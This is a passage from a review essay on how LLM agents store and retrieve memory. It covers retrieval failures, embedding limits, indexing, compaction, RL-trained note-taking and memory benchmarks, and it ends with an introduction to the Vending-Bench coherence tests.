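| "The vase on my dining table suits tall flowers." | (0, 3, 4) | 0.96 |
| "Tulips are my favourite flower." | (0, 5, 0) | 0.80 |
| "I'm cooking for six on Saturday." | (0, 0, 5) | 0.60 |
| "I've just adopted a cat." | (5, 0, 0) | 0 |

If $k$ is 3, the search returns the notes about the vase, the tulips and the guests but leaves out the one about the cat, and the model recommends lilies. Many lilies are poisonous to cats. The model could probably have warned about this if the search had included the cat.

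Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Keep It InMind*, built a test from 125 cases like this one. In another case, a user with a tree-nut allergy asks for a recipe for macarons, which contain almond flour. The researchers placed each fact, such as the allergy, in the middle of a long chat history, with 38 more sessions after it. They then asked one question that requested the fact directly and another that didn't request it but whose answer depended on it.

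Six memory systems answered the direct question correctly 76% to 100% of the time, so they had stored nearly all the facts. The best of them answered the indirect question correctly 14.4% of the time. The same language model scored 84% when the researchers put the fact in its context window. The search was at fault, since it retrieved the necessary fact at most 12% of the time.

Neither a better embedding nor more searching solved the problem. An embedding with eight times as many dimensions raised the highest delivery rate among the six systems from 5.6% to 12%. A-RAG could search up to fifteen times per question but scored only 4.8% with the smaller embedding and 7.2% with the larger. A search for "what could make lilies dangerous for this user?" doesn't resemble any stored note. "Does the user have a cat?" would work, but the agent would have to search for a cat before it had any evidence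 that the user has one.

These scores show how badly similarity search fails in such cases, but not how common the cases are. Li and colleagues discarded 700 of 1,000 candidate tasks because the fact resembled the question too closely. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), the agent judged a plain similarity search sufficient for most of 200 sampled questions. That is some reassurance about ordinary questions, although an agent that never saw the note about the cat would also judge its search sufficient.

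Search can miss the right note even when that note and the question are about the same thing. *MemFail* (2026) describes a store with a note about Amara, who writes to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. When asked whether she would write from a distant resort, the system fetched a vaguer note about her writing "during certain visits to places", and the model answered "maybe" when the correct answer was no.

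### Changing the question, the cue or the search

One remedy is to have a model rewrite the question before the search. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Wei, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking why cut logs sprout new stems. The passage they need is about meristems, the plant tissue whose cells keep dividing. On BRIGHT, a collection of such questions, the best search with one embedding per passage scored 38.1 out of 100. A system that first worked out what information the question required scored 63.4.

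Another remedy is to add cues when the text is stored. Some systems have a language model describe the situations in which somebody might need each document, then index those descriptions as well as the documents. The note about the cat might get the description "check before buying plants or flowers", which is close to the question about lilies. This is the closest RAG comes to how human experts choose cues to suit their expected use of the information. Like the experts' method, it depends on somebody foreseeing that use.

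Li and colleagues tried avoiding the search. A model kept a profile of the user in a single file of up to 200 lines, and the software put the whole file in the context window every time. The score on indirect questions rose to 68.8%. But the file can't grow with the store, so a model still has to choose in advance which facts to include.

Representing a passage by a single embedding also has a mathematical limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider a store of $n$ passages and ask how long the embeddings must be for every possible set of $k$ passages to be the top result of some question. If the chosen passages must outscore the rest by at least $2\gamma$, the length $d$ must satisfy

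$$d \geq \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

Each set needs its own question embedding, and the required margin keeps these embeddings apart, so only a limited number fit in $d$ dimensions. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $k = 10$, 10,000 passages need embeddings of at least 33 numbers, so most agents' notes are well within the bound. For a million passages and $k = 1{,}000$, the minimum is 3,296, more than most systems use. Real embedding models fall far short of what the bound permits. Weller and colleagues found that leading ones failed on questions as simple as "Who likes apples?" when the passages were statements like "Jon likes apples".

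Agents can also search for exact words, as programmers do with a tool called grep. A search for "5433" finds every line that contains that number, but a search for "port" misses the line "the database listens on 5433". *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 116 questions about long chat histories. When results went straight into the context window, exact search scored higher in all ten combinations of model and agent software, by 1.7 to 23.3 percentage points.

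That lead did not hold in every test. When the software saved the results to a file that the agent then had to open, embeddings did better in five of the ten combinations. The researchers also ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the full histories in two experiments, using their own agent software. Exact search scored higher in the first, 93.1% to 83.6%, and embeddings scored higher in the second, 92.2% to 89.7%. Many of the questions asked for exact dates or numbers, which should favour exact search.

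Neither method can detect by itself that a fact is out of date. If a store contains both the old and the new port of the test database, a question about the port matches both notes. Logan (2026) tested 40 corrections of this kind in *Continuum Memory Architectures for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. A similarity search often returned the old fact, even with a bonus for recent notes, and Logan's own system gave the better answer 38 times. Logan doesn't disclose the details of that system, so the result is better evidence of the problem than of a solution.

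### The Library Theorem

A database can search a million notes almost instantly, but an agent that opens files itself is far slower because each page it reads takes another call to the model. *The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) calculates how many pages such an agent must read to find one item.

Suppose an agent is looking for an item in a store of $N$ pages. If it has no information about where the item is, it may have to read every page, and on average it reads $(N+1)/2$. Mainen writes the number of pages read as $\Omega(N)$, which means that it grows at least in proportion to $N$.

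The top page of an index divides the store into $b$ ranges and gives the location of a more detailed index page for each. Each index page the agent reads narrows the search by a factor of $b$, so finding an item in a store of $N$ pages takes at most $\lceil \log_b N \rceil + 1$ reads, including the page with the item on it. The number of reads is $O(\log_b N)$, meaning that it grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of pages.

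A million items at 100 per page fill 10,000 pages. Without an index, the agent reads about 5,000 pages on average to find an item, and 10,000 at worst. Suppose an index page also holds 100 entries. The top page leads to one of 100 lower index pages, and that page leads to one of 100 pages of items, so the agent finds any item in three reads. If the store grows to 100 million items, the average without an index rises to about 500,000 reads, while a search with the index takes four.

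The difference grows as an agent keeps taking notes. If it writes one page at each step and then looks up one item, 1,000 steps could take as many as 500,500 reads without an index, but at most 2,899 with one.

Mainen tested the theory by having GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, look up random strings stored ten to a page. The table gives the median number of pages the model read.

| Items in the store | Pages in random order | Pages in sorted order, no index | Sorted, with index | Sorted, with scrambled index |
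|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 200 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 11 |
| 500 | 21 | 21 | 1 | 15.5 |

With a scrambled index, the model went to the wrong pages. At 500 items, its accuracy fell from 94% with a correct index to 58%, so it was following the index rather than guessing.

In a sorted store, an agent can open the middle page, see which half the item must be in, and repeat. GPT-4o-mini lost track of this procedure in larger stores, but the much stronger GPT-5.4 followed it and found an item among 500 in five reads. With an index, it took only one read, but these counts leave out the call that fetches the index, so the comparison is closer to five calls against two.

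Mainen tested GPT-4o-mini on encyclopedia entries, using a two-level index to look up facts about topics it would have met in training. It got 90% right with 100 entries but only 27% with 200. In 22 of the 30 attempts with 200 entries, it used up its 100,000-token limit, and in most of those it never opened a page of entries. Mainen's explanation is that the model relied on its training and produced plausible facts instead of looking them up. With the same kind of index, it got 95% right on 200 random strings, which it could not guess from training.

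Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the same model scored 100% on 200 encyclopedia entries when the index had only one level. It seems to have skipped the lookup when the content was familiar and the procedure was longer. Mainen reran only the random strings on GPT-5.4, so the study doesn't show whether stronger models skip the index too.

*Search, Do not Guess* (2026) found a similar tendency in another small model. The researchers examined 66 questions that the small model got wrong and its larger teacher got right. In 33 of them, the small model had relied on a false belief of its own or distrusted what it had retrieved.

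This could hurt an agent that fixes software. Many PostgreSQL databases use port 5432, so an agent might connect to that port out of habit and never check its own note that the correct port is 5433. Mainen recommends that language models build the index, because naming things requires understanding, and that ordinary software search it.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what to look up. An agent can use an index to find the entry for "cat" quickly, but only if it thinks to look under "cat", which it may not do when it is thinking about lilies.

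### How fast a store has to be

Mainen measures the overhead of memory in pages, while Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, measure it in time and ask how often an agent can consult its store without too much delay. They cite Ericsson and Kintsch's long-term working memory as a precedent and argue that retrieval speed made it possible.

Suppose the model reasons for $r$ seconds at each step and a lookup takes $c$ seconds. If the agent makes $f$ lookups per step, memory takes up a share $fc/(r + fc)$ of the total time. To keep that share at or below $\beta$, the agent can make at most

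$$f_{\max} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta} \cdot \frac{r}{c}$$

lookups per step. The table uses their figures for one second of reasoning and a memory share of 10%.

| Where the work happens | Time per lookup | Affordable lookups per step |
|---|---|---|
| Store and embedding model both on the agent's computer | 0.117 ms | 953 |
| Store on the agent's computer, embedding model over the network | 202 ms | 0.55 |
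| Both over the network | 312 ms | 0.36 |

At 0.36, the agent can make about one lookup every three steps. Most of the lookup delay comes from embedding the query, so a faster store alone would not help much.

Khan and Lipizzi then tested whether lookup speed affects how well an agent works. Two small models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, sorted 24 security alerts in four batches of six. Half the alerts were reworded duplicates of earlier ones, and the models could see only their last four exchanges. Before an agent investigated an alert, code checked the store to see whether the agent had already done so. The code had 100 milliseconds per batch for these checks. Once that time ran out, the agent investigated the remaining alerts in the batch without a check.

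| Delay added to each lookup | Duplicate investigations, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0 |
| 5 ms | 0.0 |
| 15 ms | 1.4–1.6 |
| 30 ms | 4.0–4.4 |
| 50 ms | 6.2 |
| 110 ms | 7.2 |

Each figure is an average of five runs, and a range gives the averages for the two models. The models identified about five of the twelve duplicates on their own, and store lookups identified the other seven when the code had time to run them.

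The experiment shows that speed can change what an agent does, but the size of the effect depends on the time limit. The delay made the code skip checks, because a lookup took 110 milliseconds and the limit was 100, but it didn't make the store's answers worse. Checking all six alerts in a batch would have taken about 660 milliseconds, which is less than the model's reasoning time for one step. A designer willing to wait that long could use the slow store and still catch the duplicates.

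A simpler method was to have the software put the store's contents in the context window once at the start of each batch. With this method, the agents made only 0.4 to 0.6 duplicate investigations. It can miss duplicates within a batch, so fast lookups matter most when an agent's situation changes within a turn.

### When an agent reads its store

In Khan and Lipizzi's other experiment, a user planning a trip mentioned five requirements, such as being vegetarian, and asked for the full list at the end of a six-turn conversation. The model received only the last four messages, which no longer included the requirements. Four GPT-5 models each recalled none of the five, even when the instructions described the limit.

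With tools for saving and searching notes, the models recalled 3.6 to 4.8 requirements on average. The store kept every note, but the agents could no longer see what they had already saved, so they saved the same requirement up to four times in different words. At the end they searched once and fetched the eight closest notes, where duplicates of some requirements crowded out others. Every missed requirement came from a run with more than ten notes in the store.

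Khan and Lipizzi then made the software silently skip any new note whose similarity to an existing one was at least 0.70. Average recall rose to between 4.8 and 5.0.

They traced the original misses to the agent's read policy, the rule or habit that determines when it searches its store and how much it fetches. This agent searched only when the user asked for earlier information, and it fetched eight notes. Removing the duplicates made that policy good enough. Fetching 17 notes would presumably have worked too, since no store had more than that, but the researchers did not vary the number.

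A simpler method, with no store, did at least as well. When the instructions told the model to repeat all the requirements at the end of every reply, it recalled all five in each of 20 runs. Khan and Lipizzi argue that repetition gets expensive in longer conversations. When they extended the conversation to 25 turns, repetition still gave perfect recall but cost 23% to 58% more than having no memory, while the store cost 0% to 26% more. They did not test the method with more than five facts, where a store should help most.

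The evidence is also weak because each model had only five runs per condition, the researchers deliberately chose a window too small for the task, and Khan develops the store they used. In a later repeat of the experiment, GPT-5-nano did worse because in some runs it saved the facts but never searched for them.

Saha (2026) reports a more extreme case in *Delivery, Not Storage*. A programming agent had four relevant notes in its store, working search tools and instructions to use them, but made no memory calls in 114 turns. In three other runs, software inserted notes automatically, either at the start of the task or when the agent first opened a particular file, and the notes reached the agent every time. The tool's developer ran these tests, and the numbers of runs were in the single digits. All twelve graded runs completed the task, including those with no notes, so ignoring the notes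 did not prevent success.

Letting the agent decide when to search is riskier when nothing in the situation signals that a memory is needed. In an example from *TriggerBench* (2026), a user mentions early in a conversation that there is a cello in the car's trunk, and much later says, "I've arrived." A good assistant would remind them about the cello, but an agent that searches only when asked about the past would not look. *Memory That Looks Forward* (2026) reports that ordinary RAG scored 51.62% on this benchmark's reminders. Even a search at the right moment could miss the cello, because "I've arrived" doesn't resemble the earlier remark.

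Adding an external store doesn't guarantee that an agent will do better work. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the agent has to write the information down, retrieve it at the right step and then apply it, and that it can fail at any of these.

### Comparison with human experts

Human experts organise their cues around a task. SF had a fixed set of positions before the first digit arrived, and he went through them in order at recall. An index similarly gives each item an exact address that the agent can produce again. An embedding is more like the cue of someone with no retrieval structure, because what it retrieves depends on how the question happens to resemble the notes.

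The trip-planning agent might have done better with a form that had one line for each category, such as diet or budget. It would have overwritten "vegetarian" instead of adding a fourth copy, and it could have read down the form at the end, much as the waiter JC went round the table once for each category. The form would work only if someone could anticipate the categories, a limit that SF and JC also faced. None of these studies tested such a form.

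The comparison with people supports Khan and Lipizzi less on speed than they suggest. They estimate that people take 50 to 200 milliseconds to access working memory, which by their formula allows about 0.6 to 2 lookups in a one-second step. But Ericsson and Kintsch's theory is about retrieval from long-term memory, which takes about 400 milliseconds even with a good cue. The formula then allows only 0.28 lookups per step, fewer than it allows for an agent whose store and embedding model are both on the network. Retrieval can also be much slower, as when SF needed almost seven seconds to get from a position to its digits.

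Experts evidently manage with slow retrieval. Practice made SF much faster, and he could not have kept up with the experimenter otherwise, but he still spent far more than 10% of his time retrieving. Experts also retrieve a lot at once; a chess template can bring back 18 pieces. An agent with a slow store could similarly fetch one well-organised page instead of making many small lookups.

Mainen rejects the comparison between context windows and human working memory because "the mechanisms differ too deeply". People control what enters working memory, rehearse it, and have separate systems for material such as sounds and images. Mainen finds no equivalent in language models, and instead compares an agent's files to writing, lists and library catalogues, which changed what people could work out without changing their brains.

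Khan and Lipizzi accept that the mechanisms differ. They use "working memory" for the role that information plays when an agent can use it immediately, whatever mechanism provides it. This usage is reasonable, but it means that findings about the human mechanism, such as the limit of three to five chunks, can't simply be applied to agents. Mainen's objection applies less to findings about cues. For example, although nothing in the store used for the trip-planning test works like a brain, cue overload occurred there when several copies of one requirement competed for eight places.

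## Agents trained to write and use their own notes

SF got good at remembering digits by practising for more than 200 hours. Most agents with an external store have not been trained to use it. They save and fetch notes by fixed rules or follow written instructions. Since 2025, researchers have begun to train agents to take notes, so that the agent learns from its results what to store.

### From instructions to practice

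An early scheme, *MemGPT* (2023), borrowed an idea from operating systems. A computer with little fast memory moves data to disk and back as programs need it, and MemGPT similarly moves text out of the context window and back. The model controls this with commands, such as one that adds a line to the notes in its window and another that searches an archive. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, points out that the quality of such a system depends on how well the model follows instructions and how clearly the instructions describe the commands.

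*A-MEM* (2025) lets the model organise its notes as well. It follows the Zettelkasten method, in which a scholar writes each idea on a separate card and links related cards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that each note has a description, keywords, tags and links, and that a new note can lead the model to revise old ones. Suppose the model has noted that a user has a cat, and the user later mentions that the cat chewed a houseplant. The model could link a new note about the houseplant to the note about the cat and add "check whether plants are poisonous" to the note about the cat, which would help if the user asks about lilies.

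Neither scheme trains the model to take notes, and models without that training make basic mistakes. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who adopts a dog called Buddy and later another called Scout. An untrained model treated the second statement as a contradiction, deleted Buddy and stored only Scout.

Reinforcement learning can correct such habits without anyone labelling each note as good or bad. The model attempts a task many times, a rule scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

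Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MEM1*, applied this to an agent that answers questions by searching. After each step, the software deletes older material, leaving the agent little more than the task, its latest summary and its latest search result. The agent gets the answer wrong if it drops a fact it will need, so rewarding right answers is enough to teach it to keep such facts. The agent trained on tasks that combined two questions. On tasks that combined 16, it scored 3.5 times as high as a model twice its size that lacked this training, and used 3.7 times less memory.

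In *MemAgent*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read a document 5,000 tokens at a time. After each part, the model rewrites a memory of at most 1,024 tokens, and at the end it uses only that memory to answer a question. The table compares this model with one of the same size that has a million-token window.

| Length of document, in tokens | MemAgent (7 billion weights) | Qwen2.5-7B with a million-token window |
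|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 81% | 62% |
| 112,000 | 80% | 52% |
| 448,000 | 77% | 13% |
| 896,000 | 74% | 0% |
| 3.5 million | 72% | Too long |

At 3.5 million tokens, MemAgent rewrites its memory about 700 times, although it trained on documents of only about a dozen parts. Without the training, the same scheme performed substantially worse as documents got longer, so the scheme alone doesn't explain the result. The comparison model is old, though, and the best long-context models of late 2026 are far more reliable at these lengths.

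Memory-R1 manages a store of separate notes. For each new fact, the model adds a note, updates one, deletes one or does nothing. Mem0, an untrained system, uses the same four actions. Yan and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to imitate GPT-5's memory decisions. With Qwen2.5-7B, answers scored 30.6 out of 100 with Mem0, 39.5 after imitation and 43.1 after Memory-R1's reinforcement learning. Imitating a stronger model was therefore enough for much of the improvement, and reinforcement learning added a smaller amount.

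### How Memory-R2 learns what to write

*Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to longer histories. It trained an agent on LoCoMo, a set of conversations that each span many sessions, with questions about what the speakers said. The agent reads a conversation in order, one chunk at a time, and lists the facts worth keeping from each chunk. The same model, with a different prompt, then compares those facts with its store and inserts, updates or deletes entries. It does not see the questions while building the store.

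To score the store, a separate model searches it for entries that resemble each question and answers from what it finds. This model stays the same while the note-taker is trained, so better answers must come from better notes. The score is F1, which combines the share of words in the model's answer that are in the correct answer with the share of words in the correct answer that the model includes. If the correct answer is "two dogs" and the model writes "two dogs named Buddy", the shares are 50% and 100%, and F1 is 67%.

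An agent could do well by storing nearly everything, so the reward subtracts a penalty for size:

$$R = \text{average F1} - 0.3 \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{m}{s} - \alpha\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens in the store, $s$ is the number in all the sessions so far, and $\alpha$ is the share that the agent may store without penalty. If $\alpha$ were 20% and the store had grown to 30% of the conversation, the penalty would be 0.03.

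The agent goes through the same conversation several times and makes different choices each time. Training then compares the rewards. The advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation for the group. If four attempts score 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, the first two have an advantage of 1 and the others of −1. The model becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the first two attempts and less likely to repeat what it did in the others.

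It is hard to tell which of an agent's choices deserve credit for its success. Suppose a programming agent writes down the port of the test database at step 40 and needs it at step 1,040, and that having the note raises its chance of success from 50% to 60%. It would succeed on average 2.4 times in four attempts with the note and 2 times in four attempts without it. Chance alone often produces a bigger difference, and the attempts also differ in a thousand other choices. More attempts would reveal the note's value, but each one takes over a thousand steps. MemAgent's training gives every rewrite of the memory the same credit for the final answer, whether or not that rewrite helped.

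Memory also makes the comparison between attempts unfair, because what the agent writes early changes the situation it faces later. Suppose the user mentions a dog named Buddy in session 3 and another named Scout in session 9. In one attempt the agent stores Buddy, and in another it forgets to. Both attempts handle session 9 equally well, by adding Scout to the existing notes. But in the second attempt the agent gets the number of dogs wrong, so training discourages what it did in session 9, even though the mistake was in session 3.

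Memory-R2 deals with this in two ways. It bases the reward for each session on the questions whose evidence comes from that session. It also picks some sessions at random and replays each one on its own several times, reloading the store each time as it was before that session. The replays start from the same notes, so if one adds Scout and another replaces Buddy with Scout, the difference in their scores reflects what the agent did in that session. The software asks the questions for a replay immediately after the session. This gives quick feedback but misses it if the agent deletes the note six sessions later, so training also uses the full attempts.

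The next table gives LoCoMo scores for systems that all use the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The right-hand column shows a language model's ratings of whether the answers are correct. These are higher than the F1 scores because F1 penalises correct answers that are worded differently from the reference answer.

| System | Trained to manage memory? | F1 | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary similarity search | No | 9.0 | 12.2 |
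| A-MEM | No | 26.1 | 40.8 |
| Mem0 | No | 30.6 | 53.3 |
| MEM1 | Yes | 26.6 | 50.8 |
| MemAgent | Yes | 40.7 | 71.5 |
| Memory-R1 | Yes | 43.1 | 61.5 |
| Memory-R2 | Yes | 50.6 | 81.0 |

Memory-R2 had a small advantage because it trained on a fifth of the conversations, while Memory-R1 trained on a tenth. In another test, Yan and colleagues kept a larger answering model fixed and replaced only the untrained note-taker with the trained one. F1 rose from 30.6 to 49.7, which is strong evidence that the notes improved.

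The replays contributed less than their prominence in the method suggests. Without them, F1 fell only from 49.7 to 46.6. Starting training with 8 sessions and moving on to 16 and then 32 mattered far more. When the agent trained on 32 sessions from the start, F1 was 24.1, and the store lacked 47% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, compared with 7% for the full method. Early mistakes spoiled the store for every later session, and the agent had little chance to learn from the result.

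The method is still far from solving the thousand-step case. LoCoMo's conversations average about 26,000 tokens, according to the Memory-R1 paper, so a current context window could hold dozens of them. The method also relies on labels that link each question to the session with the evidence, which an agent that spends three days fixing a program doesn't have.

### Compaction

Many agents take notes in a simpler way, called compaction. When the context window is nearly full, the software has the model summarise its record, then restarts the model with the summary in place of the record. Claude Opus 4.6 relied on compaction in Anthropic's longest web-search tests, and OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has its own method for handling a full window. MEM1 and MemAgent are extreme forms of compaction that compress after every step or every few pages.

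Each summary can lose something, and the next is based on what is left. Du calls this summarization drift and gives the example of an instruction on the first day never to call the production database directly. The instruction is important but comes up only once, so it may be in the first summary but gone by the third. If each summary had an 80% chance of keeping such a detail, the detail would have a 51% chance of surviving three summaries and an 11% chance of surviving ten. Du recommends also keeping the full record in an external store. That preserves the instruction, but the agent still has to look for it, and may have no reason to once the summary no longer mentions it.

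Du reports that agents trained with reinforcement learning in a system called Agentic Memory learned to summarise before the context window was full, although nobody had told them to.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemGym*, measured how compaction affects an agent's work by running the same model on the same kind of task with and without it. The software compacted the record whenever it reached 100 messages or 32,000 tokens.

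| Task | Model | Tasks completed without compaction | With compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults in code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.8% | 42.8% |
| Fixing faults in code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| Fixing faults in code | GPT-OSS-120B | 22.3% | 19.1% |
| Customer service with tools | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0% | 58.7% |
| Using websites | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.3% | 35.0% |

On websites, a summary with fixed headings did better than a free-form one and raised the score to 38.6%.

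Xu and colleagues explain the pattern by what the agent can look up again. A programming agent's progress is in the files, so it can reread anything the summary left out. A web page may not show which items the agent has already dealt with, and a customer's earlier requests exist only in the conversation. The explanation is plausible, but the customer-service result is shaky. In another run with the same model and number of tasks, the score without compaction was 57.6%, which is 7.6 points above the first baseline, a difference nearly as large as the 8.7-point gain.

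Compaction didn't help the agents solve any coding problem they couldn't solve without it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the limit on these tasks was the model's reasoning. The test was also mild, because the software shortened the coding records by a factor of only about 1.3 to 1.5.

### Tests that separate memory from reasoning

An agent that fails a long task may have forgotten something or reasoned badly, and the final result looks the same either way. A test of memory therefore has to hold the reasoning model fixed and use tasks that require information from earlier in the task. Son, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, show how easily such a test can go wrong. They compared eight pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair used the same questions, but only one had access to a store of the system's past reasoning. Accuracy was 1.5 percentage points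 higher with the store, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 4.6.

The researchers don't conclude that memory is useless, because each question came with its own evidence and nothing the system learned from one was meant to help with another. The store contained something similar enough to retrieve for only 24% of questions. Earlier versions of the test had seemed to show benefits, but memory didn't cause them. In one, memory appeared to add 37 points because the researchers had fixed a fault in reading multiple-choice answers in only one of the two conditions. In other runs, the system had already answered the same questions and was retrieving its own answers.

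MemGym includes two artificial tests that avoid this problem. In one, the agent answers questions about a program, and the answers depend on facts it can't recover from the code. With 500,000 tokens of history, A-MEM answered 75% of the questions correctly, while an agent without memory answered 20%. A system called LightMem did worse than the agent without memory, apparently because it discarded too much.

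MemGym's other artificial test requires the agent to combine facts from several scientific documents. Xu and colleagues replaced the names and numbers with invented ones, because leading models could otherwise score 0.70 to 0.85 from their training alone. On questions that required three linked facts, ordinary keyword search scored 0.81 and A-MEM scored 0.71. On questions that required five or six, keyword search fell to 0.43 and A-MEM to 0.52. A-MEM's links can lead to a passage that doesn't resemble the question, and similarity search usually misses such passages. Two of MemGym's researchers, Wujiang Xu and Kai Mei, also developed A-MEM, so an independent repeat of the test would be useful.

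In *LongMemEval-V2*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked whether memory can make an agent as knowledgeable as an experienced colleague. They collected records of agents using particular websites and wrote 451 questions about how those sites behave, such as which steps a task takes and which errors recur. The longest histories contained about 500 of these records and 115 million tokens. Each memory system read the history, received a question and returned at most 200,000 tokens of evidence. A small model, the same for every memory system, then answered from that evidence.

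| Memory system | Correct answers | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | None |
| Similarity search, with notes on each record | 48.5% | Under 1 second |
| AgentRunbook-R: searches separate pools of observations, events and advice | 57.8% | 26 seconds |
| Codex, searching the records as ordinary files | 69.3% | About 180 seconds |
| AgentRunbook-C: a coding agent with instructions, a list of contents and search scripts | 72.5% | About 124 seconds |

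Codex, which had no special design for memory, beat AgentRunbook-R by 11.5 points. The guidance in AgentRunbook-C added another 3.2 points and saved time. Part of Codex's lead may come from its model, because Wu and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.4-mini and the search systems with the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

Qwen3.5-9B often answered wrongly even when it had the right records. When Wu and colleagues gave it only the records that contained the answer, it got 60% of the answerable questions right. It got 83% when they cut the records down to the relevant moments and added notes on useful procedures.

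*AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested notes in Slay the Spire 2, a game where a player builds a deck of cards over hundreds of decisions. People win 16% of games at its lowest difficulty. Before each decision, the software gives the agent a fresh prompt containing the rules, the current state and any notes the experimental condition allows, but no transcript of the game so far. The team released records of 298 games, and their main comparison uses 50, all played with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

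| What the agent received | Games won |
|---|---|
| Basic prompt, no notes | 3 of 10 |
| Fuller prompt, no notes | 4 of 10 |
| Strategic advice written by people | 6 of 10 |
| Strategic advice that a model wrote from templates | 6 of 10 |
| Advice written by people, plus summaries of past games | 6 of 10 |

Each piece of advice had a trigger, which described the situation in which the software should show it to the agent. A chess master's template similarly links a type of situation to a plan. The summaries of past games didn't add any wins, although ten games are far too few to rule out a benefit. Even the difference between three wins and six could easily be chance ($p \approx 0.37$).

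### Whether the skill transfers

SF's training with digits didn't help him remember consonants. Trained agents have shown somewhat broader transfer, but mostly to tasks of the same kind. Memory-R2 trained on two conversations and then improved on three other benchmarks, mostly of conversations, with F1 on one rising from 27.9 to 50.6. MemAgent trained on questions about documents and also got better at summarising them. But Zhou and colleagues trained a separate version of MEM1 for online shopping, so its results don't show that skill at answering questions transfers to using a website.

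The experiments in *MemGym* only partly support its opening statement that memory systems developed on chat benchmarks "transfer poorly" to coding and web navigation. Compaction helped little with coding, but A-MEM, whose developers had evaluated it on chat, was the best system on the hardest versions of both artificial tests. None of the memory systems compared had been trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether trained note-taking would transfer.

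Another part of the study gives more direct evidence that what a model learns about memory can be narrow. Xu and colleagues trained a small model to predict whether a summary had lost information that would change the agent's next action. The model was almost perfect on new examples from the coding tasks it had trained on, but it performed close to chance on the full sets of examples with other kinds of summary or from websites.

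Notes can also fail to transfer from one model to another. Cheng and colleagues gave two other models the advice and summaries that Gemini had used. Qwen's average game score rose from 14.6 to 26.9, but DeepSeek's fell from 41.3 to 33.8, and neither won any of its five games with the notes. With so few games, DeepSeek's drop may be due to chance.

Training resembles human practice most closely in how the agent learns to anticipate what its notes will be used for. SF knew he would have to repeat the whole list in order. MemAgent has a similar advantage because it has access to the question while it reads. Memory-R2 has to choose its notes before any question arrives, as the waiter JC had to store an order before he could use it. It can do so only because the training and test questions are of the same kind. Notes it had learned to write for factual questions would probably be of little use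 if a user asked it to imitate a speaker's style.

The resemblance is weaker for retrieval. SF practised storing and retrieving with the same cues, whereas Memory-R2 learns to write notes while a fixed similarity search retrieves them. The reward does depend on whether that search finds the right note, so training may teach the model to word its notes so that the search can match them. Training also made Memory-R2 faster, but only because it writes shorter outputs. Each word takes as long as before, whereas SF came to store and retrieve each group in less time.

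### Memory design or a better model

Some of these results suggest that developers should put their effort into better models rather than special memory systems. Codex outperformed the purpose-built search systems on questions about websites by opening and searching files, which it had learned to do for programming. On coding tasks, the stronger models lost little or nothing through compaction, while the weakest lost three points. In Slay the Spire 2, the choice of model mattered much more than the notes. Gemini averaged 70.4 without notes, while Qwen averaged 26.9 with them.

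Du takes the opposite view, that whether an agent has memory often makes more difference than which model it uses. The best evidence in the survey comes from MemoryArena, a set of tasks in which later sessions depend on earlier ones. Agents completed over 80% of the tasks with an active memory and about 45% with only a long context window.

Both can be right, because the tasks differ in what the agent can find out again. A programming agent that forgets a detail can reopen the file, and a better model will realise sooner that it should. But an agent can't work out a customer's request by reasoning if the request appeared only in a deleted conversation. It needs some record of the request, though a capable model may need only a folder of plain files to keep one.

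Better models may also make training like Memory-R2's less valuable. Its smallest model, with 3 billion weights, improved most, from an F1 of 10.3 to 46.8. MEM1, MemAgent, Memory-R1 and Memory-R2 all used models of 3 to 14 billion weights, which are far weaker than the leading models. A leading model might keep the note about Buddy when Scout arrives, even without this training. But developers may be training their models to take notes as part of general training on long tasks, in which case some of the apparent general improvement comes from practice at using memory.

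## The vending-machine tests of long-horizon coherence

In early 2025, language models could match specialists on many exams, but they had not become the digital co-workers that some people expected. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had speculated in 2024 that they were held back by a lack of long-term coherence. Backlund and Petersson (2025) set out to measure this coherence in *Vending-Bench*. They founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses.

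A long and difficult task is a poor measure of coherence, because an agent may fail it for lack of skill. Backlund and Petersson therefore chose running a vending machine, a job made up of easy steps. If an agent can order crisps in the first week but not in the tenth, the failure is not due to a lack of skill at ordering.

### Running a simulated machine on $500

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. It searches the web for wholesalers and emails them orders. A second agent, standing in for a human worker, stocks the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies. A formula calculates daily sales from prices, product variety, the weather, the season and the day of the week.

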